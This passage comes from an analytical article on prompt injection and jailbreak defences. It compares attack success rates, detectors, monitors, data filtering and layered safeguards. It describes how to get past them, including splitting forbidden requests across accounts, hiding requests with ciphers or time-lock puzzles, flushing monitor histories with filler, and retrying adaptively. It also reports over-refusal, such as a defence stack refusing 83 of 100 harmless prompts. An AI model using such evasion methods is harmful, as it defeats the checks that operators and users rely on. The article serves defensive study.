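The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success by number of attempts on a benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan. The first three rows below come from this benchmark, which has 1,130 injections that worked on several models in a public competition. The figures for Opus 4.5 are from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat and were measured while the model operated a computer through its screen.

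| Model | One attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | About 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates grow quickly with the number of attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5%, which would give 99% after 100 independent attempts, but the true figure can't exceed 50%. In a separate test of Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each, and 0.56% of them succeeded. If every attempt had had the same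 chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have broken. Only 13 did, so some must have broken repeatedly.

Each additional target also gives the attacker another attempt. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 inboxes and each agent has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is two, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Commenting on the Opus 5 figures in July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concluded that developers cannot prevent prompt injection in general but are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, though, and by September Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives Opus 5 attack success rates of 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15, about twice as high as before. Some of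 the increase may come from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which were on in the new test and pass some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 did best, with 0.1% and 1.0%. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most reached between 24% and 53%.

A better attacker changed the results far more than extra attempts did. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table below shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on. The probes in the last column inspect each tool result before the model acts on it.

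| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst without any change to the model. With probes on, the stronger attacker still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model in the table.

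All of Fable 5.1's failures came from requests that the cybersecurity classifier had handed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But Gray Swan had tuned the earlier attacker on older Claude models. If it did the same with the stronger one, nobody has yet shown how well Fable 5.1 resists an attacker tuned on Fable 5.1 itself.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's results for agents that use a web browser. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this holds only with Auto Mode, a setting that adds two detectors. Without them, 3.7% of attempts succeeded. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the newer version of this test, but the Fable 5.1 card explains that red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so they weren't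 adapted to Fable 5.1's own defences.

Anthropic calls its coding test highly permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. The company argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they attack, and that each repeated attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice them.

### What the attacker learns, and what the defender can do about it

An attacker can often see a detector's verdict, and a user whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. A confidence score reveals more than a yes-or-no verdict, which reveals little each time. Nasr and colleagues gave their search both the flag and the confidence score when they attacked the filters. In one of Anthropic's own jailbreak tests, an automated attacker similarly learns when a classifier has blocked it. It has 400 calls and can return to an earlier point in the conversation.

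An outsider who plants an injection usually sees much less. The job applicant may get only a rejection, which could have many causes. However, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are free to download, so an applicant who guesses which one the company uses can test sentences against it as often as they like without the company knowing.

Prevention tends to reveal less to an attacker than detection does. If a trained model ignores the white sentence, the manager gets the correct answer and the applicant gets no feedback. In a jailbreak, though, the attacker also learns from the model's replies. The attacker in the study by Deep and colleagues learned from partial leaks as well as from blocks. If the developer publishes a trained model's weights, the attacker can learn more from them than from any detector's verdict.

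The advantage of a detector is that the defender learns something as well. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and raises a flag with probability b, and the company bans an account after r flags. The attacker succeeds before the ban with probability

1 − (b / (p + b))ʳ

With p = 0.2%, b = 50% and a ban after five flags, an attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once before being banned. Without bans, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance. But an attacker with 100 accounts would have an 86% chance even with bans, so the method works only if new accounts are hard to get. The company can't ban people after a single flag, because most flags are false when attacks are rare. Slowing down a suspicious account does less harm to an innocent user than closing it.

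Banning accounts works better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. The account flagged for a prompt injection belongs to the victim, so the company would have to block the email sender or web page that delivered it, and an attacker can easily replace either one.

Flags also supply training data, and developers can retrain a classifier quickly. Anthropic had a classifier ready for the Amazon technique less than three weeks after it suspended Fable 5. Past records also help show what an attack achieved. SecurityWeek reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

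Prevention alone doesn't record failed attacks. If a trained model ignores 999 planted instructions and follows the next one, the company has no list of the 999 failures that would have shown somebody was trying. It can store every prompt and search them later, but it needs a detector to do that.

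## What can neither training nor detection stop?

Adaptive attackers look for text that a defence handles wrongly, but some attacks succeed even when the defence works as intended, for example because each message is harmless on its own or because the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

### False information without an instruction

Suppose an applicant with one year of PyTorch experience writes "three years" in ordinary black text. The manager's question tells the model to rely on the résumé, so the model should answer "yes". The résumé contains no planted instruction, so training the model to ignore such instructions doesn't help, and a detector that looks for them correctly reports none. To give the manager the true answer, a defence would need information showing that the statement is false.

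Geng and colleagues tested this kind of attack on PIArena. The model answered factual questions from retrieved passages, and the attacker planted false information in those passages to cause wrong answers.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.43 | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 0.91 | 0.48 | 67% |
| SecAlign++ | 0.78 | 0.50 | 58% |
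| DataFilter | 0.83 | 0.35 | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 0.91 | 0.42 | 82% |
| DataSentinel | 0.80 | – | 44% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | – | 74% |
| PIGuard | 0.91 | – | 81% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.00 | – | 1% |

PIGuard and PromptArmor made no real difference. SecAlign++ reduced attack success to 58%, but it answered fewer questions correctly when there was no attack. On these figures, users would get more correct answers with SecAlign++ than with no defence only if at least about 65% of inputs were contaminated. DataSentinel stopped nearly half of the otherwise successful attacks, perhaps because some of the planted passages contained wording that resembled instructions, but its utility on clean passages fell from 0.91 to 0.80.

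Attackers also mix false information with instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In one case from 2025, a plausible business email presented sending an employee's details to an outside system as a routine, authorised step. The attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing. According to OpenAI, classifiers between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such emails, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI had already written that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

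OpenAI responds by trying to limit the damage. It compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the employee, so the company's software limits how much any customer can receive. In ChatGPT, a mechanism called Safe Url checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

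Like CaMeL and Progent, this limits an agent's actions, so it can't correct a wrong answer that the manager reads on a screen. Geng and colleagues hope for defences that check whether content is true. For the manager, that would mean comparing the résumé with a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a former employer's records.

### A harmful goal in harmless pieces

A user can also divide a forbidden request into permitted ones. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set out the general argument. A complex text w consists of parts, e₁ to eₙ, and a structure S that combines them:

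w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Even if w is forbidden, every part of it may be harmless. A user who knows S can request each part in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. Each request is then harmless, so the model is right to answer it and a detector is right to let it through. Refusing a part would also mean refusing everyone else who wants it. Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform an innocent step in a poisoning.

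A user gains little from the attack without knowing both which parts to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that supplies single letters is no help to anyone who doesn't already know the text.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case in which people obtained remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each step of recruitment, for tasks that honest applicants also ask for help with, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions.

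The researchers measured how much such an attacker gains, using 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards divided each question into harmless-looking ones, sent these to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly and 18.7% under the best jailbreak. Dividing the questions raised this to 50.6%, though some of the right answers were presumably lucky guesses. This method helped most against the models that refused most. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% of the questions when asked directly, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than dividing the questions.

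Brown and colleagues also found that divided requests are harder to detect than jailbreaks when a classifier checks one request at a time. Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided requests. Training it on examples of both raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

### Judging the whole history

The usual defence is to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them as a group, which raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping only the most recent prompts worked less well, because an attacker can push the revealing ones out of the record with harmless filler. Filler still caused many false alarms when the most suspicious prompts were kept instead.

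In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some agents were carrying out a divided harmful task, and others were following a planted instruction. The researchers let each monitor flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. They also recorded whether its first flag came "in time", between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. These are the results with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, as the monitor:

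| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Divided tasks caught | Caught in time | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| Whole history | What the requests add up to | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole history | The agent's action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |

Reading the whole history helped, but the monitor that judged the user's requests did no better than chance on injections, because the requests in those attacks are innocent. Judging the agent's action worked for both kinds of attack.

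Timing remained a problem. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag stops the attack, but a monitor that flags such steps will also interrupt harmless work. With most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the cases in which the agent refused as soon as the task turned harmful. The 10% limit on false alarms is also generous. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so the transcripts may be more uniform than real ones.

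### Requests from accounts that nobody can link

A defence that judges a user's history must know which requests came from that user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread their requests over several accounts. If a service receives three harmless requests from three new accounts, they may come from three unrelated people or from one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The service's records are identical in both cases, so even a better classifier can't tell them apart using those records.

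The researchers then worked out what protection costs. To stop a divided task, the service needs to block only one of its pieces, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest ordinary users request. Let D be the number of ordinary requests for the cheapest piece, added up over all the harmful tasks, and B the number of ordinary requests that the service is prepared to block. If the attacker tries once and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the others, the lowest attack success rate that any rule can guarantee is

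ASR = 1 − B / D, or zero if B is larger than D

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that models refuse, and collected 11,393 ordinary requests for the same pieces of functionality. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of the ordinary requests, or 17.5%. A service willing to block only 1% of them, about 114, could not reduce the attack success rate below 94%.

A service can do better if its regular users keep the same recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then treat newcomers more strictly. This advantage disappears when attackers can retry. An automated attacker that saw only whether each request was allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

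The researchers also tested ten actual policies. One was adapted from *TwinGate* (2026), which compares each request with the history of all traffic and needs no user identifiers. None stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of the similar ordinary requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones.

The test favoured the attacker, because at least ten ordinary requests also asked for each piece. The formula gives a better result for the defender when hardly anyone else wants a piece, since D is then small and blocking the piece affects few ordinary users. Demand may be that low for some specialised knowledge about pathogens, but this is unlikely for common programming functions.

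Sun and colleagues suggest reliably linking accounts to people, making new accounts costly, or controlling how people use the answers. Anthropic's vetting of biologists and security professionals is a version of the first approach. Strong identity checks reduce privacy and shut out some legitimate users.

### Public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the guard classifier or continue training it until it stops refusing. This mainly affects defences against jailbreaks.

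Removing a model's refusals is now routine enough that researchers use the resulting models as research tools. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the attacker's own model was a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusal behaviour removed. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, tested filters on versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral further trained to answer harmful questions.

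*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem. It warns that these models may continue to spread the dangerous abilities of leading models within a few months of the leading models' release.

The most promising response is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model not to use some of what it knows. The knowledge remains, so a little more training can get the model to use it again. If the developer removes the dangerous documents before pretraining, the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject.

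*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models pretrained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, roughly the text of 2,000 books. This was more than ten times the resistance provided by the best safeguards added after pretraining. Whether this is enough depends on the attacker. The paper notes that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

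The 2026 study applied the idea to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. In models with at least 35 million parameters, this worsened predictions for viral proteins but not for other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

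Filtering training data can't fix models that are already public. It also removes knowledge without removing the ability to use it, so a user can still put a dangerous document in the prompt and ask for help with it. The knowledge is withheld from virologists as well as attackers. Filtering suits subjects that developers can separate from the rest. Hacking is harder to filter than virology because much of the skill is ordinary programming. Like refusal training, filtering offers no real protection against prompt injection.

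### What a text means

Some researchers have argued that the limits are mathematical. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024) showed that if training leaves any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can bring it out. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can easily find that prompt, so training could still make attacks much harder.

Glukhov and colleagues made two arguments about the limits of detection. In the first, a provider forbids its model to write programs that behave in certain ways, such as viruses. A filter then has to decide from the code whether a program would break the rule. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, says that no method can decide this correctly for every program, unless the rule permits all behaviours or none. So no filter can apply such a rule to a model's output without error.

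Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they add that virus detection is hard in practice too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that sometimes errs, or one that blocks any program it can't analyse.

The second argument applies to text of limited length, and it has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden when the reader knows how to decode it.
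2. The model can apply any encoding that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

For any output z and any forbidden text y, some code turns y into z. The reader may know that code, so z may be an encoding of y, and by the first premise the filter must forbid z. Since z could be any output, the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

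The conclusion depends heavily on the third premise. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, or methods that read the model's internal states. They also point out that an attacker has to choose the code before knowing what the model will write. The proof is also extreme in treating every conceivable code as equally worrying, even though a code that turned a page of forbidden instructions into the single word "yes" would itself have to contain the page.

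They advise treating the problem as one of computer security and separating trusted from untrusted users and data, much as FIDES later did.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, removed the need for a code that only the user and the model know. Their argument assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see its weights, which is true of most guard classifiers. It also assumes that the filter has to accept ordinary prompts, that these prompts vary greatly, and that time-lock puzzles exist. Somebody can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a long calculation.

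The best-known puzzle asks for the value of

r^(2ᵗ) mod n, where n = p · q

Here p and q are prime numbers known only to the puzzle's maker, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Everyone else has to square r t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The maker can reduce the exponent to e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then calculate rᵉ mod n. For example, if p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring ten times gives 16. The maker finds e = 1,024 mod 40 = 24, and 2²⁴ mod 55 is also 16. If t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings, while the maker's work would hardly grow.

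The argument then goes as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. With some adjustment, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts normally uses random digits to choose each word. The attacker gives it these digits instead, and it writes an ordinary-looking harmless prompt.
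3. The model reads the prompt, works back to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell this prompt from a harmless one, it would be a quick way to distinguish puzzles from random digits, which the assumption rules out. It has to accept harmless prompts, so it accepts this one too.

A similar argument applies to the model's answers. An answer may hide something that does harm only after a long calculation, and an output filter can't recognise it without doing that calculation. This holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model, as long as the people or systems that receive the answer can calculate for longer than the filter can.

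According to the theorem, a model exists for which every fast outside filter fails. The researchers construct that model by adding the special behaviour in the third step, and they acknowledge in the 2025 version that this behaviour may be contrived. No developer would knowingly build such a model, and the theorem doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way. It does rule out a guarantee that a small filter will protect every model whose internals it can't access.

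The 2026 version adds experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through, and ShieldGemma, a small guard model from Google, let through 79%. Disguising the prompts with simple ciphers raised these rates to as much as 88% and 92%. These results show that a model can sometimes decode prompts that its guard can't, but they only weakly support the theorem. A somewhat larger guard could easily decode such ciphers, and a filter could refuse coded text, though this would inconvenience some honest users. Neither defence would work against the prompts in the proof, which look ordinary.

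Ball and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. Their proof doesn't establish this for models in general, and it covers only filters outside the model. A probe reuses the protected model's own activations, so the proof doesn't show that it must fail, but nobody has proved that a probe would recognise a request hidden in this way.

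## What is gained by combining defences?

Every defence lets some attacks through, so developers usually run several at once. Suppose the company that screens résumés has a detector that misses 10% of the doctored ones and a model that obeys 5% of the instructions planted in them. A planted instruction succeeds only if it gets past both, which happens with 10% × 5% = 0.5% of doctored résumés if the detector and the model fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that the miss rates of independent layers multiply.

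The rule breaks down when the same attacks beat both layers. If the detector misses every résumé that the model would obey, 5% of the attacks succeed, and the detector has added nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for cases in between. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂,

ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ]

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 when they are independent and positive when attacks that beat one layer tend to beat the other. In the résumé example the second term is about 0.065ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 gives a success rate of 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

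A company that combines a detector with a prevention-based defence needs to know how often the model obeys the attacks that the detector misses. This may be far more often than it obeys attacks in general, because the planted texts that get past the detector may be the most plausible ones. If the detector misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys half of those, 5% of all attacks succeed.

### Which layers fail together

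Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between defence layers on 560 harmful actions of the kind an agent with tools might propose. One layer was ordinary code that compared each action with 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
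|---|---|---|---|
| Code and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g, with g = √(p₁p₂)

Here P is the share of attacks that both layers miss. The code and the judge together count as 2.1 layers, and the two judges as 1.3. Replacing one judge with a model from another company hardly helped. Two judges from different companies counted as 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for two from the same company. Some harmful actions are harder for any language model to recognise, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%.

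Adding code to language-model judges helps because the judges fail by misjudging what an action means, while code fails when nobody has written the right pattern. The code missed 53% of 87 harmful actions from cloud computing and related fields, which its patterns did not cover. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the code's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the code and judges together caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those cases. Improving one layer may therefore not improve the combined defence.

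Layers can also differ in the evidence they use. Anthropic's probe and separate classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, and CaMeL's policies don't depend on how a planted instruction is worded. Different training data should help too, though the evidence for this is weaker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, two probes trained on the same examples had the most similar failures of any pair, but the difference from other pairs was too small to be conclusive.

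Nobody tested Yang's layers against an attack adapted to them. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to stop it.

### A stack under an adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed adaptively attacked a stack of seven jailbreak defences as a whole. They placed the stack around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. It consisted of two filters for odd-looking text, two probes, a protective prompt, a vote over altered copies of the request, and a guard classifier. The attacker knew the defences and searched for combinations of fluent sentences that would get a harmful request answered.

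None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. Six layers without the guard classifier let through 57% of the requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six. The researchers had predicted 47% by attacking each layer separately and counting the requests that got past all six, so measuring layers one at a time made the stack look safer than it was. Adding the guard classifier cut the rate to 2%, but that classifier let through only 3% by itself.

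Most of the layers contributed little because they blocked almost none of the attacker's prompts. One filter and one probe blocked none of 800. The guard classifier's effectiveness also depended on the attack. When another language model rewrote the requests instead, the guard let through 19%, although that attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while the undefended model refused 8. If any layer can block a prompt, false alarms add up, and independence makes this worse. Two independent layers with false positive rates a and b together flag

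1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the harmless inputs, which is nearly a + b when both are small. Here the seven layers did flag many of the same prompts, and counting every prompt that at least one of them refused gives 60. The other 23 refusals appeared only when the layers ran together. The protective prompt and the vote over altered copies change what the model writes, and the other layers then react to the changed text. The harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Vicuna is also much weaker than current models, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

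### A filter pipeline from 2025

*Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline* (Rao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for its best pipeline, which has three stages. A simple classifier scores the words in a prompt, a database compares the prompt with stored attacks, and two neural classifiers look for toxic language and jailbreaks. A prompt that any stage flags never reaches the protected model, gpt-oss-20b. The pipeline blocked 1,405 of 1,456 fixed attacks, and none of the other 51 succeeded.

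The word classifier alone blocked 96.5% of attacks, the same share as the whole pipeline, so the other stages apparently added nothing. The model also resisted most attacks itself. When the researchers left out the word classifier, only 15 of the 719 attacks that reached the model succeeded.

The word classifier blocks 13% of harmless prompts, although the paper says it rarely blocks them. The paper treats "harmless" as the positive class, so the classifier's "sensitivity" of 87.0% is the share of harmless prompts let through, and its "specificity" of 96.5% is the share of attacks blocked. The pipeline therefore blocks at least that 13% of harmless prompts, which is far too many for most services.

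### Gains on Claude models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows what classifiers add to a model already trained to resist injections. An automated attacker made up to 200 attempts at each scenario while the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker eventually succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without the classifiers and 57.1% with them. These percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic gives for the same kind of test in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, so the improvement is about three scenarios.

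The table adds other tests from the two cards, all with the models' reasoning switched on. The February per-attempt figures are for the first attempt, while the September ones average over all attempts. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, except in the browser test, which allowed ten.

| Model and test | Attempts that succeed, without → with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without → with safeguards |
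|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, coding (February) | 18.3% → 1.6% | 70.0% → 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use (February) | 17.8% → 9.7% | 78.6% → 57.1% |
| Opus 5, coding (September) | 2.7% → 0.4% | 67.5% → 27.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding (September) | 9.3% → 2.1% | 77.5% → 45.0% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use (September) | 0.07% → 0.07% | 14.3% → 14.3% |
| Fable 5.1, browser (September) | 2.6% → 0% | 9.1% → 0% |

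The September coding rows come from the earlier of Gray Swan's two attackers. Against the stronger one, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by about three quarters, but the number of scenarios broken only fell from 38 to 36 out of 40. A persistent attacker can overcome much of the protection a detector adds by making more attempts. If a detector cuts the success rate per attempt to a quarter of what it was, the attacker needs roughly four times as many attempts.

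Only the browser test used two detectors, one on incoming text and one on outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The absence of successful attacks is consistent with that, but nobody had adapted the attacks to either detector.

How much an added layer helps depends on its quality. In a browser test with an attacker that made up to 100 attempts per scenario, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Stronger safeguards are not always the better choice. On Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in one of 389 browser scenarios with the safeguards launched alongside Opus 4.5, and in three with the updated set. Anthropic preferred the updated set because it raised a fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic.

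Layers can also weaken each other. In the September coding row, a cybersecurity classifier meant to stop jailbreaks passed 95% of the answered requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, as with the stronger attacker, so the classifier had made prompt injection easier. Switching models made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public competitions, so the problem may be limited to attacks that work unusually well on Opus 4.8.

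### Google's layers for Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes the layers around its Gemini agents as of November 2026. In its example, a user asks why last month's electricity bill was $389, and Gemini searches the user's email and the supplier's website. A fake promotional email contains a hidden instruction to send details from the inbox to an outside link. The layers are as follows, in Google's order:

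| Layer | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Runs browsing and code in an isolated virtual machine | Prevention |
| Safety classifiers | Scan emails, web pages and files before the planning model reads them | Detection |
| Checks in the model | Look for signs of injection and help the model treat outside text as information | Both |
| Outbound link rules | Limit, in ordinary code, where Gemini can send information | Prevention |
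| Policy Guardian | Checks commands and file changes against fixed rules, and has a language model judge unclear cases | Both |
| Action Safety Agent | Compares an action with the user's request and the earlier steps, and asks the user to confirm if the stakes are high | Detection |
| User takeover | Hands the browser to the user at sign-in pages | Prevention |

If the classifiers miss the fake email and the model follows its instructions, the link rules can still stop the data from leaving. Google added these rules because no detector catches every injection. User takeover protects the password more simply, because the password never reaches the model.

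Several layers rely on trained models that read much of the same material, so their failures probably overlap, as the judges' did in Yang's study. The link rules and the isolated machine are likely to add more protection than another classifier would. Google tests the layers together against planted injections, but it published no success rates with this description.

### Does stacking help against a determined attacker?

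Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences one at a time, so their study did not measure how well combinations work. They argue that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day, and this standard also applies to a stack of defences. An attacker can treat the stack as a single defence and search for one text that gets past every layer. Earlier work on image classifiers found that combining weak defences doesn't always help against attackers who do this.

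Developers reply that they are trying to increase the resources an attack requires. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues that layers of defence force attackers to use more resources or to switch to methods that are easier to spot. But Google has also written that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that a company solves once and moves on from.

The developers' argument holds when the layers push an attack's success rate below the break-even rate. If an attempt costs the attacker c and a success is worth G, that rate is c / G. For example, if sending an email costs one cent and hijacking an ordinary inbox is worth $10, the break-even rate is 0.1%, so layers that cut the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% make the attack unprofitable. If the inbox belongs to a bank's finance director and is worth $10,000, the break-even rate is 0.0001%, and the attack is still profitable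 with the same layers in place.

Combining defences reduces the harm from mass attacks, which are probably most of the attacks a service sees. It doesn't make a valuable target safe if the attacker can keep trying, and each attempt takes little money or effort when the attacker practises on a copy of the system. A company should add a defence if it stops attacks that the others miss without causing too many false alarms, and the company can only find that out by attacking all the defences together.

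### Choosing a mix

The developer of a model that runs its own chat service mainly has to stop jailbreaks. It can use every method because it controls the weights and can see each user's history. The best core seems to be refusal training backed by a probe and a classifier. The probe and classifier should decide together rather than block separately, because false alarms add up across millions of exchanges. Five independent layers that each wrongly block 0.05% would together block about 0.25%, or 25,000 out of 10 million harmless exchanges. Slower checks that lead to a review rather than a block can catch more without interrupting users.

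An agent that reads the open web takes in text that anyone could have written, and a successful injection can make it move money or leak files. Limits on actions should come first, because they still work when the model has been fooled. Fixed rules can cover the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to new addresses. For the many tasks where nobody can write a precise rule, the agent can rely on a model trained against injections and on detectors that check incoming text and outgoing actions. When a detector flags a page, the agent should skip it and continue where possible.

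A **small firm using someone else's model**, like the company that screens résumés, can't train the model or probe it. Its most important choices are which model to rent and what the model may reach. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for attack success rates for each kind of use and for repeated attempts, and to commission independent tests. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, argues for limiting access because an agent can't leak a file it can't read. His company sells data access controls, but the point holds.

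A firm that uses a model through the programming interface may get fewer safeguards than users of the developer's own app. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the Claude.ai system prompt than through the programming interface without one. Good instructions are easy to add and can help a lot. In Claude Code, a system prompt and a reminder attached to each file raised Opus 4.6's refusals of malicious requests from 83.2% to 99.6%. The model also helped with 95.6% of permitted requests, up from 91.8%.

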